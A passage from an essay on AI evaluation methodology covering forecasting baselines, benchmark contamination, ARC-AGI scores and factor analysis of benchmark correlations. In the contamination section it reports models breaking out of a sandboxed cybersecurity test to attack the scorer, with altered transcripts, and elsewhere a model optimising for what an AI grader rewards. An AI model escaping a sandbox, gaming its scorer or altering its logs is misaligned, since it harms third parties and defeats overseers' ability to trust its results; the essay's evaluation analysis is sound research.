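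Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index had fallen from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index adds the market's average error across all questions to each forecaster's adjusted score before converting it. That average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions entered the pool, so everyone's index fell. Human and AI indexes can therefore be compared only if they come from the same month.

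### Comparisons on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old baselines by asking its best human forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions as AI systems in the same season. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the Pro team in each season, where zero means the teams did equally well.

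| Season | Bot team against Pro team | Significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment's July reply cited the large lead of Metaculus's Pros over the bots, but that lead lasted only until mid-2025. The Metaculus results support FRI's conclusion more strongly than FRI's own data do, because the people and the bots answered the same questions in the same season. They still leave room for a modest gap, since the 95% interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions.

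The same data show how much the result depends on whether individuals or groups are compared. The spring teams were almost level, but Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros ranked above every individual bot. Combining forecasts helps because errors partly cancel out. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.117, but their median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the median also does better, scoring 0.49 against an average of 0.517. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compared one model with the median of a crowd.

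Even the ranking of individuals depends on how scores are combined across questions. Metaculus ranks by total points, which favours people and bots that answer every question. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. By average score it would have come fifth, behind four Pros, though an average over fewer questions depends more on luck.

AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Such a contest compares AI with whoever chose to enter, and *Telling the Future* describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to stringent head-to-head tests.

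The best AI systems are therefore probably about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions with clear outcomes. The comparison is less certain for other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), written after conversations with people at FRI, reports that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

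FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The new round should remove the objection about the date and have superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. But if FRI again collects one set of forecasts from a few people per question, Good Judgment's complaints about teams and updating will still apply.

### Fixing the comparison before the test

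The two sides argued for months about what 39 people did in July 2024 and whether those people represented human ability at its best, though they agreed on how every event had turned out. The same kind of dispute will arise in any domain with an external standard, because a natural outcome makes the scoring objective but doesn't determine whom to compare the AI with or under what conditions. Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on who entered each contest, and METR divides by a human acceptance rate that depends on a few dozen old patches. In CEO-Bench, the final cash balance is exact, but an evaluator who wanted a human baseline would still have to choose between a student, a shopkeeper and an experienced chief executive with a finance team.

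Evaluators can prevent much of the argument over a human comparison by publishing how they will make it before anyone sees the results. They should give people and AI systems the same tasks in the same period with the same information, and report the typical individual's score as well as the combined group's. If they supply a strong hint, such as a market price, they should also report the score for simply repeating it. To claim parity, they also need to set in advance how close two scores must be to count as equal.

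That margin determines how many tasks the people have to do. With 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' score relative to the market has a margin of about 0.017 either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing this one to 0.005, roughly the size of Cassi's lead, would take about 650 questions. Two years after the superforecasters answered 90 market questions, a third of the questions had still not resolved. An evaluator who wants a recent and precise human baseline therefore has to favour questions that resolve quickly, and any claim of parity then covers only short-term forecasting.

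## Protecting the test from leakage and over-optimisation

Even a fair human comparison means little if the AI system has seen the answers. Researchers call it contamination when answers leak into a system's training data or turn up in a web search during the test. Developers can also optimise a system for the metric without seeing any test tasks. A benchmark can become saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

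### Signs in the scores

Contamination tends to produce a gap between tasks that could have leaked and tasks that could not. Suppose a system answers 52% of a benchmark's old questions correctly, but only 40% of new ones written to the same standard. If L is the share of old questions that leaked, and a is the system's real success rate, then

score on old questions = L + (1 − L) × a

If a model scores 40% on new questions and 52% on old ones, the difference implies that 20% of the old questions leaked, assuming the model answers every leaked question correctly. The new questions might be harder, though, so the evaluator should also test a model trained before either set existed. If that model also does worse on the new questions, difficulty explains part of the gap.

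This comparison can miss a system that developers have trained towards the metric, because that training also raises scores on new questions in the same style. A sign of this is a score that rises while a related measure doesn't, as when METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. User opinion can also hint at the problem. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is a reason to check the model's scores against human judgement.

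Saturation is the easiest to see. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026 that all scored 98.5%. Two of them, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 99.95% and 35% on the newer ARC-AGI-3, a difference that ARC-AGI-1 could not have measured.

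### Five ways an answer can reach the system

The usual defence against contamination is to keep the test tasks secret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that secrecy blocks only one of five routes to contamination.

| Route | What reaches the system | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, perhaps reworded or translated | Keeping the tasks secret |
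| Derivative | The published material that the task came from | Tasks that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome of the event in question | Events still undecided when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that all the tasks share | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, then comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Sealing the test environment and reading the logs |

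A secret medical benchmark built from published case reports is exposed to indirect leakage from the day it is finished, because the reports are on the web and can end up in a model's training data. Searching that data for copies of the test tasks won't detect this, and it can also miss direct leaks if the questions have been reworded.

A private set has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't inspect its tasks for faults, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to the company's servers. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two private sets of 55 games each. One is for testing commercial models, and only a few partners ever receive the other.

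Whether a model can acquire answers during a test depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. The answers may be in a software project's history or on a web page. Sealing the environment is the main protection, but it can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity benchmark, with some safety settings deliberately relaxed, broke out of their sealed environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI first said the breach had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer. Investigators also found altered transcripts, so reading the logs would not have been enough. Angulo and colleagues draw no conclusion from this one incident about how often such breaches happen.

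Two outside coders also checked 41 documents that report or discuss AI evaluations, and none addressed all five routes. But the coders often disagreed about when a category applied, with a median kappa of 0.21, so the five routes work better as a checklist than as a way of grading other people's reports.

### How a replayed forecast leaks

Forecasting tests such as ForecastBench guard against leaks by asking about events that are still undecided, but evaluators must wait a long time for results, and the questions differ from round to round. A backtest removes the wait by asking about an event that has already been decided and letting the system use only information from before a chosen date.

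*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces such a test, FABench, with 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for April to June would exceed 0.6%. The quarter had ended by then, but the statistics office did not publish its figure until 13 August.

A model trained after that date may remember the figure, and filtering its sources can't remove that memory. Wang, Wang and Deng checked for this by running the models without any tools. The best scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, only slightly better than always answering 50%, so the models don't seem to have known many outcomes. That check will stop working as developers train models on later data, and the questions will then have to be replaced.

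Web search can leak later information in less obvious ways. An old address may now show an updated page, and today's search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. FABench therefore combines live search with an archive of pages captured before the cutoff date. A language model withholds any live page that contains later information or whose timing is unclear. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including some legitimate ones. The model is not given the question or the answer. A filter that has the answer can bias the remaining evidence. In another backtest, a filter that had been given the answer removed an award forecast published two days before the announcement because the forecast was right.

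The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. Some backtests write questions from news articles that report the outcome. In one of these, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. FABench mostly uses events that were pending on the chosen date, but reports that some of its questions were written with the outcomes visible.

Even a few leaks matter, because forecasting scores are close together. A system that scores 57.5 on the Brier Index would score about 58.6 if it had perfect information on one question in twenty. In FABench's standard setting, GPT-6 Astra came first with 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 57.5, so leaks on that scale could change the order. Leaks probably don't explain the overall benefit of search, since the archive alone, which can't contain later pages, produced about four fifths of the gain.

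### Building tasks unlike any seen before

The makers of ARC-AGI tried to prevent both contamination and narrow training by making every task new. But the private test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were similar to the public ones, so a developer could have a model write more puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, when given a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code, though the prompt had not mentioned it. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, which isn't surprising given how much of it is public, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score.

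ARC-AGI-3, announced in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. To catch games that were too alike, they checked whether one short program could solve two of them. They also made the private games different in kind from the 25 public ones.

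For each level, the score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, which is the median among the people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The designers cap the ratio at 1.15. A system that needs 20 actions where the median person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

At launch in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, while the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, the gap between people and machines was still very large, but about half as wide as the reported scores suggest.

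### Why one model scored both 70.3% and 100%

The gap closed within months. The table gives scores on the private games that the foundation uses for commercial models.

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

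The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The standard set-up discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. The adapted set-up keeps the reasoning and uses software to summarise the older part of a long game. OpenAI had tried the adapted set-up on the public games in July, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argued that a benchmark always measures the settings along with the model, and that evaluators should use the settings customers get. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a shared set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. It now publishes both results.

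Both positions are reasonable, because the set-ups suit different claims. The 100% score supports a claim about the system as people can use it. Keeping reasoning from move to move is a general feature that gives no help specific to these games, and the human players could do it too. The 70.3% score supports a narrower claim about how well the model plays when it has to write down everything it will need. Someone comparing companies' models under identical rules may prefer the 70.3% score.

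The choice of set-up also changes which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%, but its highest score in ARC Prize's list is 97.7%, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% on the adapted one at every level. A score on a test like this is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the memory and effort settings.

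The results are strong evidence that the latest models can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people do. It is less clear how much of the rise came from general ability, because developers had months to train on invented games in the same style and outsiders can't tell whether they did. François Chollet, quoted in a comment on Hacker News, had expected the test to last about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. The foundation doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real activity.

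### Giving up part of the old recipe

Purpose-built puzzles are only one way to make a test harder. In the May 2026 newsletter that recommended entering AI in human contests, Epoch AI argues that the classic design for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. That design uses text-only, easily graded tasks that take experts a few hours at most and that human experts do better than machines. Models have now mastered so many tests of this kind that, in Epoch AI's view, a new one has to lack at least one of those properties.

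Tests that go beyond text still left models room to improve in May. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right. Tests could also use longer tasks, such as a series of card games in which a player has to improve from one game to the next, or writing a compiler as good as the ones programmers use. Including tasks that are hard to grade brings back the problems of expert judgement.

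The argument is persuasive as a diagnosis, but relaxing one property may not delay saturation for long. Epoch AI suggested that ARC-AGI and other video-game benchmarks arguably belonged in the group that goes beyond text. ARC-AGI-3 was still easy to grade, and people still did better on it than machines, but GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it four months later.

For an evaluator who wants an objective metric, the most attractive property to give up is human superiority, because the scoring can stay automatic.

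### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer program can check a proposed solution. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product can take years.

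Unsolved problems have no answer key that can leak, at least until somebody solves one and publishes the solution. Training towards the metric does less harm than usual, since a correct solution is worth having however the system reached it. Unsolved problems can also test for abilities beyond what humans have achieved. These differences from ordinary hard questions already matter, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers.

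Unsolved problems make a poor scale, however. Nobody knows how hard each one is, and some may have stayed open only because few people tried. A system that makes real progress without finishing scores the same as one that makes none. The problems also take a lot of work to find, and Epoch AI accepts that a simple percentage may not suit them and that each is better treated as a case study. An evaluator may also have to decide how much of a result belongs to the system, as with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Faisal describes as the work of the mathematician Levent Alpöge together with Claude.

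Success on open problems doesn't guarantee success on easier-looking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

Optimisation tasks avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's examples include making numerical programs run faster and improving another AI model by further training. Partial progress counts, and scores can keep rising past the human result used as a reference point.

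### How long benchmarks last

The ARC series gives a rough idea of how quickly tests now stop being useful. The ARC Prize Foundation calls ARC-AGI-1 durable from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on it. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months on the adapted set-up, though scores on the standard one still have some room to rise. The three tests come from the same designers and use different scoring rules, so they can't establish how long tests last in general.

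Tests built from real jobs seem to stay difficult for longer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 50% thirteen months after its release. That could be because freelance projects are complex, but developers may also have put less effort into them than into a famous puzzle contest.

### A rule for retiring a domain

An evaluator can calculate when a benchmark has stopped being able to show progress. Suppose a new system passes every task, while the previous best failed k of them. If the two were equally good, the chance that all k differences would favour the same system is

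2 × (1/2)^k

If a new system solves every task the best system failed and fails none that it solved, the two-sided p-value from an exact McNemar test is 6.3% when the best system failed five tasks and 3.1% when it failed six. At the usual 5% threshold, a pass-or-fail benchmark therefore can't show a significant improvement once the best system fails five tasks or fewer. The best system reaches that point at a score of about 98% with 240 tasks, but at 80% with 25. Failures on broken tasks should not count, so the evaluator has to check the remaining failures by hand.

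An evaluator has reason to replace a test's tasks when the best systems reach the ceiling on them, or when a system does much better on them than on equally hard new ones. In both cases, the domain may still be useful. If the score keeps rising while experts see no improvement, the evaluator should change the metric. A domain is ready to retire only when the best systems also reach the ceiling on new, harder tasks that practitioners have drawn from it, under a metric those practitioners still trust.

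A retired domain should no longer be used to measure progress, but it should still count towards any claim about generality. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the meaning of "intelligence" has shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that used to be hard. An evaluator who deleted each field as AI mastered it would cause the same drift, because only fields that AI does badly would remain, and no system would ever look more general. In the claim about fifty fields of desk work, a retired field stays on the list as a pass. Each new system should still attempt a few fresh tasks from it, since a newer model can be worse at tasks an older one did well.

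## Checking that the domains measure more than one thing

Fifty test domains can all measure the same thing, even if the tasks are secret and the fields come from a proper sampling frame. Suppose every system that does well at bookkeeping also does well at contract review, and every system that does badly at one does badly at the other. Once we know the bookkeeping scores, the contract review scores add almost no information about which system is better.

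The names of domains are a poor guide to whether they measure different things. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) looked at correlations between scores, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no such relationship. MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, has questions in 14 subjects from biology to economics, but across models the subject scores correlate at 0.95 on average. BigCodeBench has only one label, practical coding, yet 93% of its task pairs correlate weakly. Drawing its tasks from seven software libraries instead of one barely increased the variety, so Sha and Zhao think variety comes more from the kind of reasoning a task requires than from its topic.

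### The effective number of tests

If twelve tests were unrelated, each system's strengths and weaknesses would partly cancel out in its average. If the tests rise and fall together, there is much less cancelling. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the formula for repeated human ratings, and it works for tests too. When k tests each have variance σ² and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average is

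(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of n independent tests would have variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent tests that the k correlated ones are worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard. The effective number of benchmarks is therefore 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.79), or about 1.2. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1/0.79, or about 1.27.

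| Average correlation | 12 domains are worth | 50 domains are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 50 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that all the tests have the same variance, which evaluators can arrange by rescaling the scores, and that every pair has the same correlation, which is rarely true. Suppose eleven tests correlate with each other at 0.95 and a twelfth is unrelated to all of them. The average correlation is again 0.79, so the formula again gives 1.2 independent tests. That is correct for a plain average of the scores, which mostly reflects the eleven, but an evaluator who weighted the twelfth test properly would have about two independent tests. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, gives the general version, which uses every pairwise correlation instead of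 the average.

Effective numbers from different studies may not be comparable. Sha and Zhao use another measure, the participation ratio, and find that the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models, have an effective number of about 1.7. When all correlations are equal, the participation ratio replaces r with r² in the formula, which would give 1.5 instead of 1.2 for Zhu's twelve benchmarks. The 1.2 is only a rough figure, because Zhu's 0.79 is an average of rank correlations and the formula is derived for ordinary ones.

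A low effective number is a problem only if the goal is breadth. The standard formula for the reliability of a combined test, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives 0.98 for the same twelve benchmarks. Their average is therefore a very consistent measure of whatever they share, though we can't tell from the formula what that is.

The calculation also applies to graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses it on a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlap, and finds that the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges.

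### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each system and a column for each test. It looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why the columns rise and fall together. With a single factor, the model is

score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale, the one-factor model predicts that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first should correlate with the second at 0.72 and with the third at 0.63, and the second and third should correlate at 0.56. If the second and third correlate at 0.85 instead, one factor with these loadings can't account for it, and the analyst may add another factor that both tests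 load on.

Extra factors nearly always improve the fit a little, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Parallel analysis compares the real table with same-sized tables of random numbers. The analyst keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in nearly all the random tables.

A factor summarizes correlations, and the analyst chooses its name. Calling it "reasoning" or "general ability" is an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

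### Zhu's study of economic benchmarks

Zhu wanted to know whether benchmarks of paid or practical work, such as GDPval, measure something that ordinary AI tests miss. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (tasks in a computer's command line) and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which an agent deals with simulated customers. The other eight covered knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

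Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before analysing the data. The first, that one factor would dominate, held. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, compared with 1.8 in random data. The second factor accounted for as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, less than the 1.6 that random data could produce, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

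The second hypothesis concerned release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. This was just short of the 15-point threshold, and Zhu reported it as a failure. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The drop was 24.1 points when the analysis used only one configuration per model.

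The third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor once the date trend was removed. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so they did not. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor, but so did a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69). Two of the economic benchmarks loaded less strongly than either of these (0.54 and 0.50), so "economic" seems a poor name for that factor.

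To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but it may have been zero on the fourth, τ²-Bench.

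The gain depends on the statistical method, which Zhu's plan had not specified. The gain appeared with two linear methods, which fitted the data best. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. I would give the linear results more weight because 96 rows are few for tree methods, but the gain is fragile.

Oddly, in the table of predictions, the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation, far less than the simple average, although it was supposed to represent what the benchmarks have in common. Zhu mentions that the data only weakly determine the factor's direction, which is a reason to trust the simple average more.

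### Reading the two verdicts together

Zhu's structural test showed no economic factor, but several factors predicted scores better than one index in the predictive test. These results are compatible. The economic benchmarks would count as a separate factor only if they had enough variation of their own to stand out from random noise, which is hard to achieve with 96 rows. The predictive test requires only that several factors predict a score slightly better than one index does.

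Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. So the leaderboard contains slightly more information than a single index can capture, but the extra information isn't specifically about paid work. GDPval is worth reporting in its own column, but a high score there isn't evidence of a separate ability to do paid work.

Zhu recommends running both tests on any new benchmark. A benchmark that passes both adds a new construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks, and one that passes neither mostly measures general progress again. This is a sensible screen, but both tests compare benchmarks only with each other, so a benchmark that passes both might still not predict how well a system does a real job. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the eleven predictors, so the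 study doesn't show how well non-economic tests alone would predict economic ones.

### Whether benchmarks measure the concepts they name

Factor analysis derives the groups from the scores. Another approach is to group benchmarks by what their makers say they measure, then check whether the scores fit those groups. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same concept convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different concepts discriminant validity. If two reasoning benchmarks rank models very differently, at least one of them may not measure reasoning, or their makers may mean different things by "reasoning".

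Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concepts their makers described. They excluded four because the best models' scores were too close together and four because answer formats distorted the scores, then compared the remaining 48 in pairs by how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

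Ability benchmarks passed the first check, since those in the same group generally agreed with each other, but failed the second, since they often agreed just as well with benchmarks from other groups. Summarisation was the exception. Desai and colleagues also tested whether one estimated ability per model predicted individual answers as well as a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, separate abilities improved prediction by only 0.012 between pairs of ability benchmarks with the same concept, and by 0.011 between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

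The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Many benchmarks for the same concept, including refusal and bias, agreed weakly or even ranked models in opposite orders. Separate abilities had a larger advantage here, 0.032. An evaluator who measured refusal with one benchmark might have reached a different conclusion with another. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a safety concept can have several parts that needn't go together. Desai and colleagues compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five different signs.

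The distinction between refusal and over-refusal did hold up. Tests of over-refusal, in which a model wrongly turns down harmless requests, ranked models in roughly the reverse order of the refusal tests. Treating the two groups of tests as measuring separate abilities gave an advantage of 0.062, the largest for any pair of concepts.

Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate from whether they shared a scoring format and whether they shared a concept. A shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all the others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. An evaluator could therefore mistake a difference between graders for a difference between abilities.

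Some benchmarks seem to measure a different concept from the one they are named for. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

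The study covers only single-turn tasks that a computer can score, and many of its models are now old. The main findings were similar for models from before and after October 2024, but they may not hold for long agent tasks. Desai and colleagues also did not control for overall ability, which could explain why so many ability benchmarks agree.

### Two explanations for high correlation

A dominant factor could mean that models have something like general ability, which helps with nearly everything. It could also appear because newer models are bigger and have had more training of every kind, so all their scores rise together without one ability causing it. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

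Several results fit the first explanation. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a strong general factor that stayed stable when the set of questions changed, along with smaller factors specific to particular benchmarks. In Zhu's study, the first factor kept most of its share of the variation after the date adjustment, as we would expect if it were more than a trend over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. But it also treats this as a limitation of current tests, since tests that all measure the same thing would also produce one dominant factor.

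The link with release dates is part of the evidence for the second explanation. In Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in that study lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. But these links with size and date don't rule out general ability, because a larger or newer model may be better at everything. Removing the date trend also removes genuine progress.

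The effects of training are harder to reconcile with a single ability. Hardy and colleagues found that, after accounting for general ability, instruction-tuned models scored much higher on an instruction-following test and lower on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The MuSR difference was less stable. Sha and Zhao found that MuSR and a mathematics test correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a group of 188 well-known ones. Much of that reversal came from the mix of model sizes, so the correlation between two tests depends partly on which models a study includes.

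I think both explanations are partly true, and scores from existing models don't distinguish them well. A controlled experiment would be better, such as giving a model extra training in one domain and checking whether it improves in others that have little in common with it. Researchers could also predict models' scores in a new domain before testing them. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test, and models with strong scores elsewhere did badly on it. That counts against a simple form of the first explanation, though the rapid gains that followed fit either one.

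Developers try to improve on many popular benchmarks at once, which can make the scores rise together. An untested domain may get none of that attention, so correlations among today's tests can't establish how a system would do there.

Correlation also doesn't reflect how high the scores are, because it depends only on the order of the systems and the relative gaps between them. Suppose three systems score 60, 70 and 80 in bookkeeping, and 2, 3 and 4 in animation. The correlation is 1, but all three are useless at animation. The animation scores would be essential for checking a claim that a system is competent in 45 of 50 fields, even though they wouldn't change the ranking.

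### Dropping, keeping and reporting domains

The evaluator needs enough systems to estimate a correlation well before acting on it. If the true correlation is 0.79, an estimate from ten systems has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95. With 96 systems, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.86, or wider if many of them are versions of the same model. The evaluator should also compare systems that were released at about the same time, or remove the date trend as Zhu did.

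Sha and Zhao suggest treating a correlation above 0.9 as a sign of redundancy, and adding a new benchmark only if its highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7. These are rules of thumb from 22 benchmarks. A domain is a reasonable candidate for dropping when

- its correlation with another domain stays above 0.9 in several groups of systems, including systems of similar age,
- systems pass or fail both domains together, and
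- the claim doesn't depend on it.

The last condition will often rule out dropping a domain. If the fifty fields came from a register of occupations, deleting one because it correlates with another would undo the sampling. It makes more sense to keep the field but give it fewer tasks, and spend the savings on fields that behave differently. A correlated domain is also worth keeping if failure there would be serious, or if the correlation seems to come from how developers currently train models.

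A low correlation between two tests also needs checking, because a bad test can seem to measure a separate ability. If half of the variation in each test is noise, the two will correlate at only 0.5 even if they measure exactly the same ability. Desai and colleagues found a fault in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. The evaluator should run each test twice and read some of the failures before treating a low correlation as evidence of distinct abilities.

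Keeping correlated domains in the set can still distort the average by counting the same strength several times. One remedy is to average the scores within each group of similar domains, then average the group results. In this invented example, one system attempts 50 tasks in each of five domains, and the first three domains are highly correlated.

| Domain | Score | Margin of error | Pass mark | Result |
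|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 84% | ±10 | 70% | Pass |
| Spreadsheet modelling | 88% | ±9 | 70% | Pass |
| Contract review | 80% | ±11 | 70% | Pass, but uncertain |
| Negotiation | 45% | ±14 | 60% | Fail |
| Animation | 30% | ±13 | 60% | Fail |

The plain average is 65%. The first three domains average 84%, and counting them as one group makes the average of the three groups 53%. A film studio could not tell from either overall average that the animation score is low, so the evaluator should publish the table and the grouping with whichever average they choose.

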